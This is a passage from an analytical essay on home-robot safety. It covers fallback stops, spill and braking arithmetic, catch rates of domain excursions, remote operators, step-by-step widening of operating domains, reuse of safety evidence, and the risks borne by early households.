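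Some harm continues even after the robot stops as intended. If it has turned on a bath tap or lit a burner under a pan of oil, the water keeps running or the oil keeps heating. Refusing to go on with a task is safe only if the robot hasn't started it or can leave things in a state that needs no further attention.

### Keeping a safe response available

Tsai and colleagues have names for the two things a robot must not lose:

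- **Protection validity:** the rules the robot is currently following correctly express what safety requires, given the present situation and what happened earlier.
- **Protection viability:** the robot still has a justified way of satisfying those rules.

A robot loses validity when it follows a rule that no longer fits, for example because it has lost track of the cloth being only half rinsed. It loses viability when it has the right rule but can no longer follow it, as when it is moving too fast with a full cup to avoid scalding the child. Safe non-completion, in which the task fails but nobody is harmed, requires both validity and viability, even while the robot is abandoning the task. If an occupant cancels a delivery while the robot is holding a hot drink, the robot still has to find somewhere to put the drink down before it starts on a new request.

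Viability is easy to lose without noticing, as a little arithmetic shows. When a container brakes steadily at *a*, the surface of the liquid in it tilts by an angle whose tangent is *a*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Keeping the tilt to 5 degrees therefore limits braking to about 0.86 m/s². Suppose a robot rolls along at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and can brake at 3 m/s² when its hands are empty. The distance it needs is

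*v* × 0.3 + *v*²/2*a*,

which comes to 19 centimetres with empty hands and 30 centimetres with a full cup. If a child steps out 25 centimetres ahead, the first robot stops in time. The one with the cup must either hit the child or throw hot tea towards them.

By then it is too late for good judgement to help. The robot had to slow to about 0.44 m/s when it picked up the cup, so that it could stop within 25 centimetres without spilling. This figure ignores sloshing, so the true speed would be somewhat lower. Slowing down hardly inconveniences the occupant, but the robot must recognise that the cup is full, that the tea is hot, and that children in this house come round corners, so viability depends on recognition too.

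### Whether the fallback needs its own domain

A fallback works only under certain conditions. For their stop, Hynninen and Kyrki assume that the arm can move freely in any direction as it slows, which it can't do between a wall cupboard and a worktop. They also assume that the container is nearly full and has a simple shape, such as a cylinder or a box, but note that coffee and beer mugs often have shapes their model doesn't fit.

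The fallback works only within its own domain, and a sceptic will ask what happens when the robot is outside it. A second fallback would have conditions too, so the safety argument appears to need an endless series of fallbacks. The original problem was that nobody could bound the home, and the same problem seems to arise in bounding the conditions for each fallback.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They define a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a given stopping routine will, with at least some chosen probability, bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. This envelope is the fallback's domain. They estimate it by starting a simulated robot in many states, triggering the stop, and training a network to predict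 the result. The real robot can then monitor itself and stop before it leaves the envelope.

However, they do this for a known task in a known environment, and a general-purpose robot has neither. Their safe final posture is standing with both feet planted and both arms raised beside the body, which is harder for a robot to adopt while holding a casserole.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, do not assume a known task. They trained one stopping routine for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, and two separate estimators of whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings. Otherwise it goes limp in a controlled way, because forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, the routine succeeded from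 96.4% of 179,650 starting states that were taken from recordings of human movement and not used in training. It worked well at speeds below 2 metres a second but struggled between 2 and 3.

The controlled fall is a second fallback, used when a check doesn't approve an attempt to stop. It has conditions too, such as nobody lying underneath. About 99.8% of the stops the check approved succeeded, and it wrongly approved 3.9% of the stops that were bound to fail. If those figures all describe the same starting states, it must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, causing a needless fall each time.

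*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study for factories, shows how the series can end, however. The robot works in a cell with one open side, guarded by a light curtain, which is a row of beams. If anything breaks a beam, or somebody presses the emergency button, the robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays there until a person resets it. It also stands still if communication fails. The robot has its own laser-based obstacle detection, but the safety argument leaves that out because nobody has established how reliable it is. The argument relies only on a broken beam triggering a stop and on the robot being able to stand still on a factory floor. Engineers can test both repeatedly without considering what else might be happening in the building.

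A home has no light curtain to stop the robot when someone approaches, and a toddler may already be beside it. But the same idea can work if the fallback's conditions describe the robot instead of the home. For example, a robot could have a wide wheeled base, brakes that clamp when the power fails and a gripper that stays shut. It would carry anything hot in a lidded tray near the floor, and move slowly enough to stop within the space it can see is clear. Its fallback would be to stand still, which relies on the brakes, the lid, the speed limit, a fairly level floor and the sensing of clear space. The robot can test its brakes every morning, weigh its load and measure its own speed.

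Only the clear space still depends on perceiving the home, and a distance sensor can check it without telling a cat from a laundry basket. The fallback therefore needs its own domain, but that domain can be a small set of ranges, even when nobody has managed to describe the home.

A chain of fallbacks can also end when the remaining risk is negligible, provided that the fallbacks don't fail from a common cause. For example, a robot that tips over because its floor sensor is wrong may well choose the wrong way to fall for the same reason.

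A fallback with few conditions works well for collisions, spills and falls, and for contextual hazards that develop while the robot is still holding the object. But no posture can fix harm that the robot leaves behind, such as the blanket on the space heater. By the time smoke appears, standing still is the wrong thing to do, so safety in that case depends on the robot recognizing the hazard.

### What the rates add up to

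Suppose a robot leaves its domain twice a day and recognizes it 99% of the time. That sounds excellent, but it misses

2 × 365 × 0.01 = 7.3

excursions a year. If one missed excursion in 100 hurts somebody, each robot does 0.073 harms a year, and 100,000 robots do 7,300. At 20 requests a day, that is ten harms per million requests. All these inputs are invented, and two excursions a day is probably high for a robot that only folds laundry, but the total scales in proportion to each of them, so it is easy to substitute others.

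The sum so far assumes that the fallback never hurts anyone. Let *E* be the number of excursions a year, *c* the share the robot catches, *h* the chance of harm when it misses one, and *f* the chance that the fallback itself does harm. Harms per robot per year are then

*E* × [(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *f*].

With *f* at one in 10,000, the fallback adds about 7,200 harms a year across the fleet and nearly doubles the total. Because the robot falls back a hundred times for every excursion it misses, fallbacks that are each a hundred times less dangerous than a miss still cause as much harm overall as the misses do.

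A maker can measure the fallback half of that formula by triggering fallbacks on purpose. Thirty thousand triggers without harm would support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of harm per fallback. A single robot could complete them in three weeks at one a minute, though the loads and surroundings would have to vary realistically. The catch rate is much harder to measure because the robot, by definition, doesn't report the excursions it misses.

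One way to estimate what share of excursions the robot catches is to have people review recordings independently and compare their list with the robot's. Suppose the robot flagged 90 excursions and a reviewer flagged 80, with 72 on both lists. The reviewer found 72 of the robot's 90, or 80%. If the reviewer found 80% of all excursions, there were 100, and the robot caught 90% of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the estimate is accurate only if the robot's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. Neither the robot nor a reviewer watching video can see that a glass is hot, so both would miss it, and the real catch rate would be lower than the estimate.

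A maker can raise the catch rate by making the robot more easily alarmed, and then the needless stops multiply. Suppose 18 of the 20 daily requests are perfectly ordinary:

| Setting | Excursions caught | Ordinary requests stopped | Needless stops per day | Harms a year from misses, 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 90% | 1% | 0.2 | 73,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 5% | 0.9 | 7,300 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 30% | 5.4 | 730 |

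Few people would keep a robot on the strict setting. They would more likely tell it to carry on when it stops, if the maker allows that. On the middle setting, an occupant who did this for just one in 20 of the excursions the robot caught would let 36 a year go ahead, five times as many as the robot misses by itself. People also learn from experience how seriously to take an alarm. A better-chosen domain makes real excursions rarer, so a larger share of the stops are needless and the owner has more reason to ignore them. If excursions came up only once in 100 requests, about five in every six stops on the middle setting would be needless.

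### Calling a person

Robots can also fall back on a human, and the first home robots depend on this. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that operators would steer 1X's NEO at first because it couldn't yet work fully on its own. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

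Continuous control by a person avoids much of the recognition problem, because someone who knows what kitchens are like is always watching. But it must be expensive, and general-purpose robots are supposed to work without it. A cheaper arrangement is for the robot to work alone and call a person when it is unsure, as robotaxis do with their human assistants.

Delay rules out relying on a remote operator in an emergency. A toddler can cross a metre and a half in a couple of seconds, and an operator needs longer than that just to work out which room the robot is in. *Physical AI* concludes that a robot needs a safe way of waiting whenever the delay is longer than its remaining safety margin. A remote operator therefore can't be the last fallback. The robot has to reach a safe state by itself, with the hot pan in its tray, before the operator decides what to do next. It also has to do this when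 the broadband fails and no operator can connect.

The number of operators needed depends on how often the robots call for help. On the middle setting, each robot stops and calls about 2.9 times a day, including needless stops. For 100,000 robots, that is about 288,000 calls a day. At three minutes per call and $20 an hour for operators, help would cost about $88 a month per robot, or about 18% of NEO's $499 monthly subscription. On the strict setting, it would cost about $225. Chores also cluster at certain times of day. If a quarter of the calls came in one hour of the early evening, the company would need 3,600 operators for that hour.

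Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators. *Physical AI* describes one remedy, which is to set the thresholds for asking so that the robot stays within a fixed budget of human attention. This keeps the call centre's workload manageable, but it ties the number of calls to the number of staff. In a week when homes become more dangerous, for example at Christmas, the robots would have to act on more doubtful cases without asking.

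Human operators also raise a privacy problem, because they need to see the room, and a frail person most needs help in the bathroom and the bedroom. Sinha and colleagues recall that in 2020 a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet, and screenshots later turned up on Facebook. Blurring people in the video would give them some protection, but the operator usually has to know where the person is and what they are doing. An occupant may reasonably bar operators from the bathroom, but the robot would then have no human help in a room where hot bathwater can scald someone.

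For many questions, the occupant is a better person to ask than a remote operator. The occupant is already there, so asking them causes no new loss of privacy and hardly any delay. They also know things that no camera can show, such as that a glass has just come out of the dishwasher. Asking works when the occupant is an alert adult in the next room who hasn't already answered many questions that day. The robot would do better not to ask a four-year-old, or a person with dementia who says yes to everything.

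## Widening the domain step by step

On the incremental view, the maker of a home robot should start where its safety evidence is good enough and extend the domain as it gathers more. The robot might start by folding towels in the flats of healthy adults, with an operator watching, and years later clear a kitchen table alone while a toddler sits on the floor. At each stage, the maker has to bound only the homes and tasks the robot currently handles, rather than homes in general, but it also needs a sound way to extend that boundary.

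Companies that develop automated driving already decide like this after each round of tests. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on interviews at several of them, reports that a system may progress, go on sale, operate in a restricted domain, or go back for more testing or a redesign. The companies base the choice on requirements, measurements and engineers' judgement, and there is no universal threshold.

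Regulators seem to like the idea too. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a workshop on inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Civil Aviation Authority. The participants wanted tests in restricted environments before wider deployment. They also expected difficulties when people repurpose a robot for tasks beyond its original safety limits, which happens several times a day with a general-purpose robot in a home.

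### Four directions

A maker can widen a domain in four directions, and each calls for different evidence:

- **Task:** The robot goes from folding towels to carrying soup, which brings in kinds of harm that no amount of towel folding could reveal.
- **Home:** The tasks stay the same, but the robot meets new rugs, lamps, stairs and appliances.
- **Occupant:** The robot goes from living with adults who can step out of its way to living with a toddler or a person with dementia. The rooms may be identical, but the same mistake does more damage.
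- **Supervision:** An operator first steers the robot, then watches it, then waits for its calls. Nothing in the home changes, but mistakes that somebody used to catch now reach the occupant.

Even when the domain widens in only one direction, the loss of performance can vary considerably between tasks. In *HomeLoop*, Gemma's success on tasks involving hazards fell from 70.6% in the main house to 47.1% in the other ten, while its success on tasks about people entering the home stayed at 36.4%. The second group had just 22 combinations of home and task, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, a maker would be unwise to measure a single drop in performance for new homes and apply it to every chore.

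Of the ways to widen a robot's domain, reducing supervision is the easiest to misjudge. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, that if developers leave human interventions out of the records, assisted success can look like proof that the robot is safe alone. Suppose a fleet works 30,000 hours without hurting anyone, and operators step in 60 times. If one in ten of those interventions prevented an injury, the robots alone would have caused about six injuries, or one every 5,000 hours. The count of zero injuries therefore measures the safety of the robots and their operators together.

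Widening the domain in one direction at a time makes failures easier to trace. If a maker adds cooking and children together and something goes wrong, it can't easily tell which addition was the mistake.

### Which evidence survives a change

Widening the domain would take much less work if engineers could keep the parts of the safety case that a change doesn't affect. Change-impact analysis is meant to find those parts. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) explains that a change to the design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence in ways that may not be obvious, and that engineers traditionally look for these effects by hand.

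*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that automates part of the review of a safety case after the system changes. It takes the old and new versions of the system, a list of the differences, and a record of which parts of the safety case depend on which parts of the system. It then follows the dependencies and marks each element of the case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse".

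Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, apply the same idea to the surroundings in Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025). They have three situations in mind: a company that starts with a small domain and expands it, one that takes its system to another region, and one that moves a system into a different kind of domain altogether. Their method has four steps:

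1. Describe the domain as a model made of separate elements, such as types of floor or person.
2. Link each hazard and safety requirement to the elements it depends on.
3. Match the elements of the old and new domains through shared abstract concepts.
4. Have a program list the requirements whose elements have changed.

Suppose a robot folds laundry and tidies toys in the living room, and its maker wants to add clearing the kitchen table. An analysis might come out like this:

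| Part of the safety case | Depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never moves faster than 25 cm a second | Motors and their controller | Reuse |
| The robot can stand still without tipping | Base, load and floor | Recheck with stacked plates on a wet floor |
| The model sees a child within a metre and a half | Cameras, lighting and clutter | Recheck with a child under the table |
| Nothing the robot carries can burn or cut anyone | The objects it handles | Revise, because it is now false |
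| Harm rate over 30,000 hours | The mix of chores | Reuse for laundry and toys only |

The second-to-last row is the most useful, because the old safety case may never have had a section on burns. Much also depends on the second column. If nobody recorded that the stability test assumed a dry floor, the program will mark that test "reuse", and the robot will enter the kitchen with stability evidence gathered on carpet.

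The abstract concepts have a similar weakness. Fraunhofer IESE gives the example of "Humans at Risk", which appears in many environments and so helps engineers carry safety requirements from one to another. It usefully prompts them to ask who could get hurt in the new place. But the concept covers both a warehouse worker and a two-year-old, and a force limit that protects the worker's chest doesn't establish how much force the child's head can withstand. The institute has refined its methods on automated driving and mobile robots, where the elements are much easier to name than the contents of a kitchen.

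Learned models make the dependencies harder to trace, since no engineer can point to the part of a network that handles wet floors. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a partly automated method that examines the data instead. The method, demonstrated on a pedestrian detector for cars, estimates how a change in the inputs affects the datasets and performance requirements that the safety argument relies on. For the robot, it could show that the training images include hardly any children under tables, which the maker could address before anyone tests the robot in a kitchen.

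### What each step costs

To claim with 95% confidence that its robot causes at most one serious event per 10,000 hours, a maker needs about 30,000 hours of operation without such an event, by the rule of three. A hundred robots, each working ten hours a week, would take 30 weeks to reach that total.

If no evidence carries over from one domain to the next, each widening needs another 30,000 hours. With five widenings, the total is 180,000 hours, including the 30,000 for the first domain. The same hundred robots would take about three and a half years to work those hours, all of which would have to pass without a serious event. A robot ten times safer than claimed, with one serious event per 100,000 hours, has a 74% chance of completing any one stage without one, but only about a 17% chance of completing all six.

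A maker that went straight to the widest domain would need to gather 30,000 hours of evidence only once. Widening in steps therefore takes more evidence in total. It still makes sense because the robot is useful in the meantime, early failures involve towels instead of hot pans, and, above all, the maker can learn from each stage. A maker that learned nothing would face the same dangers three years later.

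A safety claim that holds across all chores may be poorly supported for one of them. If the maker adds cooking and it takes up a tenth of the robot's time, 30,000 hours without a serious event include only 3,000 hours of cooking. The overall claim holds, but for cooking the evidence supports a limit of only one serious event per 1,000 hours. Supporting the original figure for cooking alone would take 300,000 hours of operation with the same mix of chores.

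How much could old evidence reduce these totals? Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, reject both usual answers, which are to count all of it or none of it. Their example is a self-driving car that has worked through the winter in a city and will now work there in summer. Instead of assuming one set of odds about how safe the car is, they state a few beliefs, consider every set of odds consistent with them, and report the least favourable result. The beliefs are:

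- They are 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- They are 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. Difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

They then ask how confident anyone can be that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

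If a home robot earned credit at that rate, the 30,000 hours from one stage would replace about 3,600 in the next, and five widenings would take 132,000 hours instead of 150,000. The saving is small, though the figure is only a rough guide because the rate depends on the beliefs put into the calculation. The maker also needs grounds for believing that the new domain is no worse than the old one. It might have them when moving from family houses to the flats of single adults. But widening usually adds hazards such as soup, stairs and toddlers, so the belief is false in the cases where the maker would most like to use it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car itself unchanged and leave software updates for later work.

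The change-impact table gives better grounds for carrying evidence over. Tests of the arm's speed limit don't depend on the room, so they count in full wherever the robot goes. A maker can also stage the new danger in a laboratory, as with the hot pan and the child-sized dummy, and use hours in homes only to learn how often it arises.

Zhou and colleagues point out a problem that affects even a robot whose domain never changes. If a maker fixes the failures it found in a hundred test homes and then reports no failures in the same homes, the result partly reflects fixes made for those particular homes. The maker needs to test in new homes or apply a statistical correction. The paper also notes that risk adds up across stages. If each of six stages carries at most a 5% chance of a serious injury, the maker can guarantee only that the chance over all six is at most 30%.

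### One home at a time

The single-home boundary is the most extreme form of the incremental view. The maker sends someone to inspect the particular home where the robot will work, rather than relying on generalizations about homes. Stairlift companies similarly send an installer to measure the staircase before fitting anything.

A surveyor might spend two hours in a flat and record the hob, the floors, the stairs, the medicine cupboard, and who lives there or often visits. The surveyor and the occupants would then agree on which chores the robot may do, where it may not go, how far furniture may be moved, and which changes would require another visit. Even at $200, the visit would add 1% to the price of a $20,000 robot.

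*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports a similar effort on a small scale. Researchers worked with ten families on a robot that gives reminders, such as telling the children to do their homework. They wrote a customized plan and a day-by-day schedule for each family, then set up the robot in eight of the homes and left a two-page handout. The robot worked on its own for about four days, taking a snapshot before each reminder to check that the moment was suitable. It did no carrying or cooking, so the study is evidence that such visits are workable but doesn't show that they keep people safe.

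The survey improves safety mainly by finding features that a home either has or lacks, such as an oxygen cylinder by the bed. Random testing would need many homes to reveal those. The surveyor can also run the agreed chores on the spot. Twenty supervised attempts at each of a dozen chores would very probably expose any failure that happens in at least one in seven attempts, such as the arm repeatedly hitting a low shelf.

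One robot can't collect enough hours in its own home to assess rare harms. At ten hours a week, it would need 58 years to reach 30,000 hours. The maker has to get the rest of the data from similar homes, which the survey helps it identify. But the maker can match homes on only a few features. Five yes-or-no features sort 10,000 homes into 32 types with about 300 in each, while twenty features would spread them over about a million types, nearly all empty.

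Homes also change after the surveyor leaves:

| Change | Who notices | Evidence that survives | What the maker must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cooker | The robot, from its map | Everything outside the kitchen | The kitchen map and supervised runs of the kitchen chores |
| New baby | The parents, months ahead | Tests of the arm, brakes and balance | Force limits, and rules about what the robot may leave where |
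| Visitor | The robot, if it sees a stranger | Everything, once the visitor has gone | Nothing, if the robot has a safe routine for strangers |
| Software update | The maker | The survey and the mechanical limits | Every test of the learned model |

The boundary copes best with the cooker. People seldom move one, the robot can see that it has moved, and the effects stay in one room. (A switch from gas to induction in the same spot matters more and is harder to see.)

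A baby is a harder case, even though its arrival is expected, because the danger changes without any event that a robot could detect. A newborn stays where someone puts it, but by about eight months the child can crawl to anything the robot has left on the carpet. One extra visit isn't enough, so the agreement would have to set dates for several.

Owners won't call a surveyor every time a grandchild visits for the afternoon, so the agreement needs a standing rule for visitors. For example, the robot could treat anyone it doesn't recognize as a small child and stop handling hot and sharp things until they leave. This rule is simple and cautious, but it stops the robot from clearing the table after a dinner party, when the owner would most like it to. It also fails if the robot can't see the visitor, such as a child behind the sofa.

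The software update is the worst case because it can reach every home on the same night, when nothing in the homes has changed. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that NEO will gain abilities with every update, so each update also widens the domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which is about automated vehicles, insists that a product in service should never be without a valid safety argument. On that principle, the maker must finish the new argument before the update goes out. A company with 100,000 robots could keep up with its own updates by sending each one to 1,000 robots first and having those households test it for a combined 30,000 hours over three weeks.

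Restricting a robot to a single home bounds the home fairly well, but the robot itself and the home's guests remain the main sources of unbounded change. A maker can limit some of the change in the robot by updating it less often.

### Warehouses first, or homes first

Agility Robotics is introducing its humanoid robot Digit to warehouses before homes. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit lifting plastic storage boxes from mobile robots onto conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. A pilot there in late 2023 led to a commercial agreement in June 2024, and Digit has since moved more than 100,000 boxes. In September 2026 the company announced Digit 5, which it designed to work close to people (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). Agility says it is leaving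 homes until later because its robots still fall, which is acceptable behind the barriers of a work cell but intolerable in a home.

The steps have been small so far. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), an analysis of Agility's stock-market filing, reports that Agility had nine committed facilities but only one deployment that a customer had confirmed. Its main customer had three robots. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and an order for 1,000 robots, from a related party, ships in 2027.

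Agility reports 65,000 hours of robot operation. If no serious event occurred in that time, the record would support an upper limit of about one such event per 22,000 hours for moving boxes in areas away from people. Very little of this evidence carries over to a kitchen. The evidence about motors, batteries and balance probably does, after rechecks, but the warehouse hours included no work around toddlers, tablets or soup. The rules also change, much as they do in Fraunhofer IESE's example of a goods carrier that leaves the warehouse for the public road.

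1X is taking its robots straight into homes and relying on people to supervise them. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company aimed to make its first private deliveries by the end of 2026, with operators still steering the robots. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, the robot was slow and error-prone when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, and it did nothing by itself.

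1X and Agility are collecting different parts of the evidence. 1X's hours in homes can show how often a child runs in or a pan is too hot to hold, and how the robot's body stands up to daily use. They provide little evidence of what the learned model would do in the same situations, because a person was in control. Agility's hours test a robot working by itself, but only on one task in one kind of place. Weave's Isaac 1, with its short list of chores, comes closer to the incremental view than either, though it too has operators to help.

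Tesla has put off the question by delaying its humanoid. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the company now expects to deliver the robot to customers in late 2027 and that Elon Musk blames the hands, durability and AI.

### Who carries the risk in the meantime

Critics say that early home programmes use households as test sites. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* calls the rollout a real-world experiment in which early buyers help to train the robot. The expected number of serious events supports this criticism. If the true rate is exactly at the limit of one per 10,000 hours, households will experience three on average during the 30,000 hours that a maker needs. The families in the reminder study received $50 for four days, whereas 1X's first customers pay $20,000.

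A defender of this approach can argue that some households have to go first, because no laboratory contains real homes, and that a slow, soft robot under supervision is a low-risk experiment. This is a good argument for laundry, but it gets weaker with each widening because the later stages involve hot drinks and less supervision. Makers could at least tell the first households which stage they are in, and either pay them or charge them less.

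Consent is a harder problem. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Consumer Humanoid Home Robot* reports that early buyers must agree to let remote operators look through the robot's cameras. The buyer's children, cleaners and guests have not agreed to anything. 1X offers to blur faces, which protects guests' privacy but does not prevent accidents such as the robot spilling tea on them.

Parents accept risks for their children, and a host can warn a guest at the door, but neither helps a visiting nurse who has to come in to do her job. Pedestrians never agreed to driverless taxis either, but a regulator acts on their behalf and can order the cars off the road. Until homes have similar oversight, it seems fairer to hold the robot to a stricter limit whenever someone from outside the household is present than to rely on the buyer's signed consent.

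Commercial pressure works against all of this, because makers announce dates while evidence builds up with hours of operation. Agility raised about $465 million when it went public in November, and investors will want to see robots at work. Companies do postpone, as Tesla did, but the reasons Musk gave were about whether the robot works, not whether there was enough evidence that it was safe. Since the industry has no common threshold for evidence, a maker under pressure can settle for whatever it has. It would help if makers published the criterion for each widening before the test began. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that when a robot revises its own checks, people should first set the standard somewhere the new check can't alter it.

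The last objection is that rare harms appear only at scale, so every stage will look safe until the fleet is large. After *H* hours without a serious event, the upper limit on the rate is 3/*H*. If the maker then runs its robots for *k* times as many hours, the number of events it should be prepared for is

*k* × *H* × 3/*H* = 3*k*.

The number of events a maker risks in the next stage depends only on the factor by which its total hours grow. A maker that doubles its hours risks about three events, whether it starts with 30,000 hours or 30 million. One that goes from 30,000 test hours to a year in 10,000 homes, which adds 5.2 million hours, risks about 520.

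The number of robots is therefore a fifth direction in which the domain can widen, and a maker can control it by selling more slowly. A maker that doubled its total hours every 30 weeks would take more than four years to get from 30,000 hours to 5.2 million. 1X, by contrast, aims to be building more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 (Müller, 2026, *1X NEO*).
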